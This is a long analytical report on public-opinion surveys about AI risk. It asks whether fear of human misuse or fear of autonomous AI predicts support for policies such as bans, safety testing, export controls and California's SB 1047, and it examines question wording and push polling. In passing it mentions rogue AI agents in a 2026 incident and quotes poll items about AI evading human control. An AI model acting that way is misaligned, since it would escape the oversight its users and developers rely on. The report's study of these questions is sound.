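Much else happened in 2026. Ortutay and Sanders describe data centres as a prominent issue in that autumn's election campaigns, and President Trump was publicly resisting a slowdown. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between the two waves of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey. The second wave ended on 19 July, before the full extent of the Hugging Face incident was known, so it can't explain much of that rise. People can evidently turn against one part of the AI industry within four months for reasons unrelated to rogue agents, without becoming gloomier about AI as a whole.

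An unchanged result is just as hard to interpret, because opposite shifts can cancel out. Rutgers found that 46% of Americans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, almost the same as in late 2024. Since then, confidence had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Similarly, if the September warnings frightened Democrats and annoyed Republicans, the national figure could have stayed at 53% even though many people changed their minds.

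Comparing people who had heard of the incident with people who hadn't doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups differ in other ways. Those who follow AI news were probably more worried, or at least more interested, to begin with. Interviewing the same people twice removes that difference, since each person's later answer can be compared with their earlier one. Annenberg already does this. It interviewed 1,241 people in both waves, and their average expectations of AI's impact stayed within a few points, although many individuals changed their answers (the correlation between the two waves was 0.64).

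Such a panel would be even more useful if it asked about both fears each time. If people turned against AI in general, over data centres or politics, both fears should rise by a similar amount. If worry about autonomous AI rose by 8 points after an incident and worry about misuse by 3, the extra 5 points would be hard to attribute to a general turn against AI. The 3 points could come from that general turn or from the incident raising worry about misuse as well, and only random assignment can separate the two explanations. Pollsters can no longer collect a baseline for the summer of 2026, but if they start asking now, they will have one when the next incident comes.

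## Whether either fear predicts support for particular policies

Lawmakers may care more about which policies people want than about whether they fear human misuse or autonomous AI more. People's fears don't always predict the policies they support. Someone terrified of autonomous AI may still oppose a ban on powerful AI because they expect China to ignore it. Someone else may want strict rules to protect artists' incomes without fearing either danger.

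A fear predicts support for a policy if people who have the fear support the policy more than similar people who don't. "Predict" here means that knowing how afraid someone is makes it easier to guess their current view of the policy.

### From a crosstab to a cause

The simplest evidence is a crosstab that shows support for a policy among people who hold a fear and among people who don't. A correlation condenses much the same information into a number between −1 and 1, which shows how closely two ratings rise and fall together. Neither takes account of other differences between the two groups. Suppose a pollster interviews 500 older and 500 younger adults about a ban on powerful AI, with these invented results:

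| Group | People | Support a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Older, afraid of AI | 400 | 75% |
| Older, not afraid | 100 | 75% |
| Younger, afraid of AI | 100 | 35% |
| Younger, not afraid | 400 | 35% |

A table of support by fear would show that 67% of people who are afraid support a ban, compared with 43% of the rest. But within each age group, people who are afraid and people who aren't are equally likely to support it. The whole 24-point gap arises because older people are both more afraid and more likely to support a ban.

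Researchers use regression to deal with this problem. To compare the two fears, they could estimate an equation such as

support = *a* + *b*₁ × fear of misuse + *b*₂ × fear of autonomous AI + *c*₁ × age + *c*₂ × party + … + error.

The coefficient *b*₁ is the difference in support between people who are one unit apart in their fear of misuse but the same on everything else in the equation, including the controls for age and party. Researchers often standardise the coefficients, so that *b*₁ is the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in that fear.

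Even a large coefficient doesn't prove that the fear causes the support. People who favour a ban for political reasons may come to believe whatever justifies it, or something the regression leaves out may cause both views. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and found that concern about AI was related to how people weigh precaution against unrestricted innovation. A cautious person might worry about AI and also want to slow it down, without either view causing the other. The paper tried to explain eight specific worries, but didn't use them to explain views on policy.

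To measure a fear's causal effect on policy support, researchers would have to raise that fear in a randomly chosen group, for instance with a news report about a rogue AI agent, and then ask everyone about policy. None of the studies discussed below did this.

### Why two majorities prove little

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% favoured independent safety standards. The two figures don't show how many people gave both answers, so they can't establish that people want standards because they are afraid.

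If a share *a* of the public gives one answer and a share *b* gives a second, the share giving both is at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. Here, the share giving both could be anywhere from 59% to 73% of the public.

| | Smallest possible overlap | No relationship | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried and in favour of standards | 59% | 63% | 73% |
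| Support among the worried | 81% | 86% | 100% |
| Support among everyone else | 100% | 86% | 48% |

So people who are worried could be anywhere from 19 points less likely to 52 points more likely than everyone else to support standards. The correlation between the two answers could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.66. The truth is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the published totals are consistent with both.

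Smaller majorities are even less informative. In the Rutgers survey from the summer of 2026, half of adults were worried about AI, and 59% wanted strict regulation because of its potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Given these totals, support for strict regulation among the worried could be anywhere from 18% to 100%.

Crosstabs by age, party or education are more common than those by fear, and they can rule out some explanations. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) includes several from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. The policy in its table is government funding for AI research, which is close to the opposite of a limit on development.

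| Group | AI is very or extremely risky for society | Support federal funding for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–25 | 57.4% | 37.0% |
| Aged 26–35 | 52.7% | 47.6% |
| Aged 36–64 | 47.3% | 48.3% |
| Aged 65 and over | 44.1% | 46.8% |
| High school or less | 48.3% | 35.2% |
| Some college | 49.2% | 45.6% |
| Four-year degree or more | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| Democrats | 48.7% | 54.3% |
| Independents | 49.5% | 39.2% |
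| Republicans | 47.0% | 44.6% |

People at all three levels of education see almost the same risk, but graduates are 19 points more likely than people with no college education to support funding. Perceived risk therefore can't explain that gap. It can't explain the gap between Democrats and independents either.

The age groups look more like evidence that fear matters, because the youngest adults see the most risk and are the least supportive of funding. But only data on individuals, which the table doesn't give, can show whether the young people who oppose funding are the same ones who see AI as very risky. Perhaps the worried ones want the government to fund AI safety research, and the others just don't want to spend the money.

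### The AIMS survey

The most detailed American data of this kind come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the research organisation Sentience Institute runs to track how people see AI and its possible capacity for feelings. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyses answers that 1,098 American adults gave between May and July 2023. The sample came from commercial online panels and matched the census on age, education, gender, income, ethnicity and region.

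Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7, and Bullock and colleagues combined the answers into scores. The slowdown score covered support for public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. The ban score covered support for bans on AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentience in robots or AI systems. The average was 4.8 for a slowdown and 4.7 for bans, both a little above the midpoint of 4.

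The perceived risk score averaged responses to four statements. One was that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The other three were that robots or AI systems may be harmful to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations. The table compares this score with three kinds of trust. The coefficients are standardised, and the regression controlled for age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, political orientation and how often people encountered AI.

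| Predictor | Correlation with slowdown | Coefficient for slowdown | Correlation with bans | Coefficient for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.46 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.14 | −0.26 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

Perceived risk is clearly the best predictor of support for both a slowdown and bans. With the other variables in the equation held constant, people who scored one standard deviation (1.6 points) higher on perceived risk scored about 0.8 points higher on support for a slowdown and about 1 point higher on support for bans.

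Controlling for other attitudes changes the relationship between trust in government and policy support. Trust in government had almost no correlation with support for either policy, but its regression coefficients were positive. The difference was larger for a single question on how much people trusted governments as a part of AI systems. Answers had a correlation of −0.28 with support for a slowdown, but a coefficient of 0.08. People who trusted governments usually also trusted AI companies and the technology, and those kinds of trust were associated with less support. Among people who trusted companies and the technology equally and saw the same risk, those who trusted government more were slightly more supportive.

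However, the risk score can't separate the two fears. None of its four statements mentions people misusing AI, and a respondent who agrees that AI may harm future generations could be thinking of terrorists using AI or of AI acting on its own. Answers to the four statements were also closely related, with a reliability score (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.88, which implies an average correlation of about 0.65. Bullock and colleagues probably measured a general expectation of harm. The data are public, so somebody could repeat the regression with the extinction statement alone, though that statement doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

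The score may also not measure fear. Dreksler and colleagues point out that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that the vast majority of survey questions on AI are about what people think. Someone can believe that AI may harm future generations without being particularly afraid of it.

Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, may account for some of the relationship. Agreeing with any of the statements about risk or bans raises the score, so this bias would raise both scores. The slowdown score includes one reversed statement, opposition to regulation, which should cancel part of the bias. Support for regulation to slow AI averaged 4.90 and opposition averaged 3.40. If people had answered the two as exact opposites, opposition would have averaged 3.10, so there was a slight tendency to agree with both. The reversed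 statement may be one reason why perceived risk predicted support for bans better than support for a slowdown.

### Loss of control and misuse in Germany

A German survey comes closer to comparing the two fears. In June 2023, the polling firm forsa telephoned a probability sample of 1,506 people aged 14 and over for the federal government's press office. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) used the answers to build a Bayesian network, a map of which answers help to predict others. Researchers can use it to estimate the probability of one answer given another.

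About 70% of respondents agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable. The network gives these estimates of how people with different levels of this fear viewed the European Union's planned AI rules:

| "I fear AI will become uncontrollable" | Rules not strict enough | Appropriate | Too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 17% | 55% | 20% |
| Somewhat disagree | 14% | 64% | 14% |
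| Somewhat agree | 28% | 54% | 11% |
| Strongly agree | 48% | 35% | 9% |

People with the strongest fear were about three times as likely as people without it to want stricter EU rules. Cremaschi and colleagues attribute 87.7% of the variation in views on the rules to this fear, but their own formula and estimates imply that it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether people called the rules not strict enough. That is still a meaningful link, comparable to a correlation of 0.3. But only 23% of respondents had heard of the rules before, so many were probably expressing a general feeling that governments should do more.

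The survey's closest question to one about misuse was whether AI would spread more misinformation. This belief scored only 8.4% on the measure that produced the 87.7%. The comparison suggests that fear of lost control is the better predictor, but misinformation is an imperfect stand-in for misuse, because AI systems can also produce it by mistake.

Fear of uncontrollable AI was a much weaker predictor of support for having any legal requirements at all. About 90% of respondents wanted some, which left little variation for any fear to predict. In the network, the fear affects this answer only through people's views of the EU rules, which implies support of roughly 88% among those who strongly rejected the fear and 91% among those who strongly shared it.

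Respondents who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, explained why in their own words. The survey team coded the reasons, and Cremaschi and colleagues grouped the codes into five themes. One theme covered the loss of control, autonomy or freedom, and another covered misuse, ethical concerns and inadequate regulation. Neither theme helped to predict respondents' views on policy. Each accounted for 0.0% of the variation in support for legal requirements and 0.1% of the variation in views on the EU rules. Political leaning was a better predictor. In this group, 95% of left-wing voters wanted legal requirements, compared with 87% of right-wing voters.

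This result is less conclusive than it looks, because the algorithm that builds the network leaves out weak links and could have reduced a small but real relationship to zero. Someone who mentioned only jobs may also have feared criminals and machines. A theme that included complaints about inadequate regulation didn't predict a wish for stricter regulation, which suggests that the themes are a poor measure of what people wanted. The question that asked everyone directly about uncontrollable AI is probably better evidence, but the analysis had no equally direct question about misuse.

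### General worry, distrust of companies and trust in government

Perhaps neither fear predicts much about policy support once general worry or trust is taken into account. Part of this idea can be tested with a larger study. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, including the United States, in December 2025. They measured worry by asking whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to human society, and they also asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

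People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. The regression controlled for age, gender, education, income, occupation, ideology, knowledge of AI, trust and country. For comparison, the difference between high and low education was 0.66 points. High trust in government was associated with only 0.12 points more support and high trust in technology firms with 0.13 points more, and both differences could be due to chance.

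The relationship was not linear, though, because people exactly in the middle of the risk scale supported regulation slightly less than those who saw AI as an opportunity. Some of them may have had no strong views about AI or its regulation. The full model explained about 15% of the variation in support, so most of that variation had other causes or was noise. Around 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and careless answers would make any real relationship look weaker.

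In the AIMS data, too, perceived risk predicts policy support better than trust does. On its own, perceived risk accounts for 36% of the variation in support for a slowdown and 41% for bans (the squares of the correlations). Demographics, exposure to AI and the three kinds of trust together explained 28% for a slowdown and 20% for bans. Adding perceived risk raised both figures to 46%.

Distrust of companies may still matter. If people fear AI partly because they distrust the companies building it, a regression that holds fear constant leaves out the part of distrust's effect that works through fear. In the AIMS data, people who trusted the companies less saw more risk (a correlation of −0.39), and the coefficient for company trust on support for a slowdown shrank from −0.27 to −0.14 once perceived risk was added to the regression. Because respondents gave all these answers in a single survey,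 the data can't show whether the distrust or the fear came first.

Trust may influence who people want to regulate AI more than whether they want regulation. In an experiment within their survey, Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of invented proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in their aim (safety or innovation), who would write the rules (governments or technology firms), and whether the rules would be national or international. Aiming at safety raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points, and the effect was stronger among people who saw AI as a risk. People who trusted their government had a stronger preference for rules written by governments. That preference was weaker among people who trusted technology firms, though even they leaned slightly towards government.

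The random assignment shows that a safety aim causes people to prefer a proposal, but worry wasn't randomly assigned, so the experiment doesn't show that worry causes people to value safety.

If worry matters more than trust, people should support rules even from institutions they don't much trust. Dreksler and colleagues found in their review that people generally support regulating AI, although their trust in technology companies is low to middling and their trust in governments is often not high either. Similarly, in the Rutgers survey, Republicans had 12 points more confidence than Democrats that AI would act in the public interest, but they were only 5 points less likely to want strict regulation (57% against 62%).

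So in these two studies, general worry predicts support for regulation better than trust does. Neither study measured fear of misuse and fear of autonomous AI separately, so it is still unclear whether general worry also predicts support better than a specific fear does. In 2023, Rethink Priorities modeled how specific beliefs relate to everyday worry about AI, but that model did not cover support for policies.

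### Whether each fear goes with its own policies

If people's fears shape the policies they want, those who fear misuse should be more likely to support limits on access to AI, such as export controls, and those who fear autonomous AI should be more likely to support limits on development, such as a pause. The table shows how far the individual-level studies cover these two predictions.

| Study | What people feared or expected | Policy | Relationship |
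|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues | Harm from AI, including extinction | Slowing development | Coefficient of 0.49 |
| Bullock and colleagues | Harm from AI, including extinction | Banning some advanced AI | Coefficient of 0.59 |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Risk to society | Regulation in general | 0.63 points on a 7-point scale |
| Cremaschi and colleagues | Uncontrollable AI | Stricter EU rules | 48% against 17% |
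| Cremaschi and colleagues | Uncontrollable AI | Any legal requirements | About 91% against 88% |
| Cremaschi and colleagues | Misuse or loss of control, in people's own words | Any legal requirements | None found |

In the AIMS survey, support for limits on AI development is strongly associated with expecting harm from AI. Fear of autonomous AI could explain this, but so could a general worry about AI. None of these studies includes a question on export controls, security against theft, liability or testing before release, so they can't show whether people who fear misuse are more likely to support limits on access.

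The experiment with invented proposals offers a rough indirect test, because respondents judged rules for three uses of AI. Lundgren and Tallberg link AI in policing to worries about surveillance, which is often a form of misuse, and AI in warfare to worries about losing human control. Proposals with a safety aim were about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen for policing and 14 for warfare, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People seem to want safety about equally in both settings, which fits a general worry slightly better than two separate fears. But the settings differ in many other ways, and "safety" could mean protection from misuse in policing and from autonomous weapons in warfare.

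A proper test would regress support for each policy on separate ratings of the two fears. If the hypothesis is right, fear of misuse should have the larger coefficient for export controls, and fear of autonomous AI should have the larger one for a pause. If general worry matters instead, the two coefficients should be about equal for every policy.

How many people the test needs depends on how closely the two fears go together. If their correlation is *r*, the margin of error on the difference between their standardised coefficients is approximately

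1.96 × √(2(1 − *R*²) / (*n*(1 − *r*))),

where *R*² is the share of variation in support that the regression explains and *n* is the effective sample size. Suppose the regression explains 30% of the variation and the design effect is 1.6. With a correlation of 0.48, the average between concerns in the Clearer Thinking study, a difference of 0.1 would exceed its margin of error in a survey of about 1,700 people. With a correlation of 0.8, it would take about 4,300, because few people would hold one fear strongly without the other.

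## How the wording of a policy question changes support

Policy questions often include a reason for the policy. A pollster can justify the same safety test by mentioning terrorists who want a bioweapon or an AI system that nobody can switch off. If more people support the test when given one reason than the other, that is some evidence about which fear matters more to them. The AI Policy Institute has asked many such questions in the United States. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 59% of likely voters in June supported government tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, while 82% to 86% agreed with each of three statements about keeping AI under human control.

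The gap of about 25 points is very weak evidence that the public fears autonomous AI more than human misuse, because the questions differ in many other ways.

### The institute and its samples

The AI Policy Institute both polls on AI regulation and campaigns for it. According to its 2024 press release *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, Daniel Colson founded the institute to advocate oversight that would reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It aimed to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". A sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, builds support for its preferred policies. This advocacy gives the institute a reason to ask questions that produce large majorities. That doesn't make its figures wrong, and it publishes the wording of its questions, which anyone can check.

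According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the 1,007 likely voters in the June sample came from opt-in web panels supplied by Cint. The institute weighted the responses by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The 4.2-point margin of error implies a design effect of about 1.85 and an effective sample of about 540 people.

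The institute's younger volunteers may not be typical of their age group. Only 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. The Associated Press and NORC found the opposite pattern when they asked about the speed of AI development, as did the University of Wisconsin–Madison when it asked about AI's risks to society. The different questions and the institute's focus on likely voters could explain the difference, but young people who join web panels may also be unusually keen on technology. In 2023 the institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions, and the similar results are reassuring about the totals, though YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers.

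### What voters read in June 2026

The testing question was the first about AI. It listed "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses" as the risks federal experts would look for. Respondents then read that supporters thought the tests would catch serious risks early, and that critics feared too much government influence over companies and slower American development. Fifty-nine percent supported the testing, 23% opposed it, and 18% were not sure.

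The three control statements came later, and respondents only had to agree or disagree:

- The first asserted that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of increasingly powerful AI systems and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it (84% agreed).
- The second was that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them" (82%).
- The third was that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" (86%).

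The first statement is a bundled question because it combines a claim about danger with a demand that Congress act. Someone who thinks the risk is small but still wants Congress to deal with it cannot answer accurately.

### Why the gap doesn't favour either fear

The testing question differed from the control statements most obviously in including an objection. Eight questions in the June survey gave arguments on both sides before asking for support or opposition, and support ranged from 55% to 71%. The three control statements, which included no opposing arguments, all drew more than 80%.

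A June 2024 poll suggests how much a counterargument can change support. America's New Majority Project (2024), a conservative polling project, asked Americans whether they wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible or with limits, and 19% chose speed. It then asked about China becoming the world leader in AI and repeated the first question. Support for speed rose to 33%. No comparison group answered twice without hearing about China, so some of the 14-point rise could have come from the repetition. Still, one reminder of a possible downside may have moved opinion by more than half the gap between testing and control.

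Support for a policy falls when people hear objections to it, but a majority often remains in favour. In the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI.

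Agreement bias probably matters less than the missing objections. Suppose a share *h* of respondents agree with any statement, and a share *s* of the rest sincerely agree with this one. The poll will then show

agreement = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *s*.

If 15% of respondents agree with any statement, an observed 84% agreement corresponds to about 81% sincere agreement. Sincere agreement would be only 59% if about three in five respondents agreed with any statement, so agreement bias alone can't explain the gap.

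The policies themselves also differ. An off switch sounds like an ordinary safety feature, and the statement leaves out who would control it and what it would cost. Government testing gives officials power over private companies, which some voters dislike even if they fear AI a lot.

Support for a ban in the institute's own June survey depended heavily on the alternative offered. The survey described a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, which resembles the second control statement that 82% agreed with. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, called "regulatory guardrails", 21% chose the ban and 66% chose guardrails. This 42-point difference in support for the same ban is larger than the gap between testing and control. At least 48% of voters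 must therefore have agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI before they can control it, and also preferred guardrails to a ban. These views can be consistent, because "smarter than humans" is a higher threshold than "more powerful than today".

An earlier survey comes closer to comparing the policies in a single format. In the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), 1,000 Californians considered separate parts of a state AI bill, without arguments for or against each. Support was 74% for safety measures against hazardous capabilities, 73% for emergency shutdown, 70% for liability for catastrophic harm, and 67% for tests for catastrophic capabilities. An off switch was therefore no more popular than general safety measures when the format was the same. However, the questions didn't specify whether a person or an AI system would cause the harm, so the results don't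 show which of the two people fear more.

### The guardrails question contains both fears

The institute's best-known result is that 78% of voters preferred guardrails and 8% preferred no regulation. The guardrails option would require safety measures and security standards, including some to stop people using AI "to create bioweapons" and to stop AI "from evading human control". Because this option covers both human misuse and autonomous AI, the 78% can't be divided between the two fears.

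The alternative was also weak because it placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users rather than on the companies that make the models. The AI Policy Institute says its forced choices pair each option with its strongest objection, but this question didn't include any drawback of guardrails, such as slower innovation.

Policies don't always get such high support when the question mentions both dangers. In June, 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards. The question included both the supporters' case, which cited cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control, and the opponents' worry that China would carry on without restrictions. In AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026), from January, 58% supported a bill that would reduce liability for companies whose models pass voluntary tests of whether the models could evade human control or bad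 actors could weaponise them. Across questions that mention both dangers, support ranges from 55% to about 80%, depending on the policy and the opposing case presented.

A guardrails option that mentioned only misuse was just as popular in June 2024. According to the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*, 80% of voters preferred mandatory safety measures and government certification to prevent extreme risks, with bioweapons and cyberattacks as the examples. Respondents chose among four approaches, and the published shares add up to more than 100%, so the format must have differed from the later two-way choice. The result shows that an approach justified by misuse alone can get about 80% support, but it doesn't prove that adding loss of control makes no difference.

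The AI Policy Institute also presents its results as evidence that support survives changes in wording. Across eight questions on federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute writes that for several topics it used split-sample experiments, in which randomly chosen groups get different versions of a question. But the toplines list a reduced sample only for two background questions, about voting and party leaning, so all 1,007 respondents seem to have answered all eight oversight questions. Those questions also concern different policies. The results show majority support for many kinds of oversight, but they can't show how much a particular phrase raises or lowers support for any of them.

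### Several questions about misuse, several answers

Support varies between questions that give misuse as a reason, even within one survey. Later in the June survey, 71% supported a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release, including tests to ensure that bad actors can't weaponise them. That is 12 points higher than support in the first testing question, though both questions gave misuse as the reason and included objections. The second proposal may have been more popular because it put the duty to test on companies, while the first had government experts do the testing.

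Support for other policies against misuse fell in between. Security requirements to keep foreign governments from obtaining AI technology had 70% support, and export controls on AI software and hardware had 64%. The same share wanted Congress to give permanent legal status to the federal AI testing centre, described in the question as focusing on threats like cyberattacks and bioweapons.

In a separate forced choice, 71% chose keeping powerful AI "out of the hands of America's enemies" over developers' freedom to innovate. The first option also included maintaining America's strategic advantage, so it combined fear of misuse with national rivalry.

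The January survey used several of the same questions as the June survey, but differences between their results could come from the place, the date or both. Support for export controls, for example, was 50% in January and 64% in June. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports that the 2,830 likely voters in the January survey all came from ten toss-up U.S. House districts, whereas the June sample was national.

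| Question | January, ten House districts | June, national |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails over no regulation | 81% | 78% |
| Tests against weaponisation | 76% | 71% |
| Keeping AI from America's enemies | 69% | 71% |
| Security against foreign access | 68% | 70% |
| Ban over no regulation | 62% | 63% |
| Export controls | 50% | 64% |

Most of the figures are close, but support for export controls differs by 14 points. Party balance can't explain the difference, because support was higher in June among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

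The order of the questions is a possible explanation. In January, export controls were the first AI policy respondents read about, and 27% were not sure. In June, the question followed ten others, several of which described AI as a national security risk, and 19% were not sure. If coming first lowers support, it may also have lowered support for the June testing question, which was the first on its subject and had the lowest support of the eight questions on federal oversight. The control statements, by contrast, came after seven questions on AI.

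In January's survey, 68% of voters supported and 15% opposed holding AI companies legally responsible when people use their models to cause serious harm, such as by making bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure. Before answering, voters had read the criticism that this could unfairly punish developers for what bad actors do. The June survey had no liability question to compare this with.

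### Party differences depend on the policy

In June, Republicans supported several security measures more than Democrats did. The gap was 11 points on export controls (72% to 61%), 9 on government testing and 6 on security against foreign access. On the three control statements, Democrats were ahead by 1 to 5 points. These gaps could mean that Republicans respond to misuse and Democrats to loss of control.

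Small subgroups make these gaps uncertain. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) list 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. With the June design effect and support around 65%, the difference between two groups of this size has a margin of error of 9 or 10 points. Only the gap on export controls clearly exceeds that margin.

That gap recurs in AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), which covers a survey of 1,023 likely voters on 18 June. Republicans were more supportive of all three bills, by 9 points for stronger congressional oversight of chip exports, 11 for security checks on chips and 18 for making allies match American controls. They were also 10 points more supportive of export controls in the January districts.

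But citing misuse doesn't always win more support from Republicans than from Democrats. In another question in the June 10–11 survey, respondents chose whether the government should focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly or on reviewing advanced models for serious risks. The question listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, as the first testing question had, and added threats to critical infrastructure. Democrats were more supportive of review, by 74% to 62%, whereas Republicans had been 9 points more supportive in the first testing question.

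Republicans may have been more supportive in the first question because it described a programme that the federal government, under a Republican president, was already running. The second question made them choose between safety review and helping American business. Democrats were also more supportive of liability than Republicans in January (74% to 67%), although that question was only about misuse.

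When a survey question offered a choice between a ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. That 17-point gap is wider than the same survey's 11-point gap on export controls, which the AI Policy Institute calls the widest partisan gap in the study. The parties agree on many safety measures, as the institute argues, but they differ more when a question asks people to choose between regulation and leaving companies alone.

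Support can also depend on who proposes a policy. In autumn 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that 88% of Republicans, 72% of independents and 60% of Democrats supported the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge signed by President Trump and six AI companies. Trump's name probably explains much of the 28-point gap between Republicans and Democrats, since Democrats otherwise tend to support AI safety rules at least as much as Republicans do.

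### The dispute over California's bill

Polls on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, show the effect of wording much more clearly. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write plans for preventing mass casualties or damage, and let the state sue them in some cases if they neglected those plans. Support ranged from 28% to 80% in polls taken within a few months of each other.

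| Poll in 2024 | Who was behind it | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, California | Co-sponsor of the bill | 77% | – |
| July, California | AI Policy Institute | 59% | 20% |
| Early August, California | AI Policy Institute | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August, California | Bold Decision; promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce | 28% | 46% |
| Late August, California | AI Policy Institute | 70% | – |
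| 13–14 September, California | AI Policy Institute and an opponent of the bill | 62% | 25% |
| September, national | YouGov, for a co-sponsor | 80% | – |

The early August figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, and the national figure comes from Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

The lowest figure came from *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024). Respondents first read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years. The next question gave no argument in favour of SB 1047. It described the bill as a law that could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and said that such rules might drive companies out of the state.

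The American Prospect reported that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the wording a "push poll question" about "a made-up bill", meaning it was designed to influence people rather than measure their views. The Chamber replied that the question was based on the bill's language about penalties. But the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million to train a model, which no small startup was likely to do.

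In the institute's July question, respondents read that supporters worried people would use powerful AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also read that opponents thought supporters were fear-mongering and that the bill would create red tape, drive away companies and hurt small developers. Although the question gave both sides, the institute's polls also drew criticism because an organisation that wanted the bill had written them.

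The institute wrote the September poll's questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of AI regulation. The main question described the bill's audits, a new state board and possible lawsuits. It then gave the opponents' case, that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry and harm open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. The supporters' case, about cyberattacks and biological weapons, came last.

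The AI Policy Institute reported that 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. These results are within the range of the institute's own polls, so help with the wording from Ball, an opponent of the bill, made little visible difference. Whether a question includes both sides at all seems to matter more. However, Ball's involvement doesn't show that the opt-in sample was representative, and putting the supporters' argument last may have increased support.

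Support also looked weaker as respondents learned more about the debate. In a second question, which included more arguments, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. A third question listed prominent people and organisations on each side, and the split narrowed to 48% against 33%. Supporters' lead fell from 37 points in the first question to 15 in the third. The questions asked which side people agreed with, not whether they backed the bill, so some respondents could have sided with opponents while still wanting it to pass.

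The dispute reveals more about the effect of objections on support than about whether people fear misuse or autonomous AI. Both of the institute's published wordings give misuse as the supporters' reason, and neither mentions AI escaping human control. One question in the joint poll compared two worries, but neither was autonomous AI. On that question, 54% were more concerned about bad actors using AI and 31% about power concentrated in big technology companies.

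### Two ways of asking about China

Two survey questions from June 2024 show how the same reason can be used to support opposite positions. According to TIME, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,040 Americans about competition with China. One question offered a choice between moving as fast as possible to be first and taking a careful approach that would prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 75% preferred the careful approach.

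In the other, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and demanding tests. Another 23% wanted the United States to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. The remaining 27% chose neither.

In the first question, national security is a reason for caution, because careful rules keep weapons from enemies, but in the second it is also a reason for speed. That may be why the cautious option got less support in the second question, but the policies were also different. Restricting dangerous tools is a much smaller step than stopping every country from building powerful AI, and a voter could want the restrictions without thinking a worldwide ban is possible.

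The institute had also asked earlier about accidents, a form of autonomous harm. TIME reports that 83% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, and 82% preferred to slow development because of that risk. Few questions exclude deliberate misuse, as this one does with the word "accidentally". But respondents could believe an accident was possible without thinking it likely, and no matching question about deliberate harm appears alongside this one.

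### What a clean test would hold fixed

The table lists the main policies and the arguments for and against each one that voters read. Figures are from the national survey of 10–11 June 2026 unless the first column gives another source.

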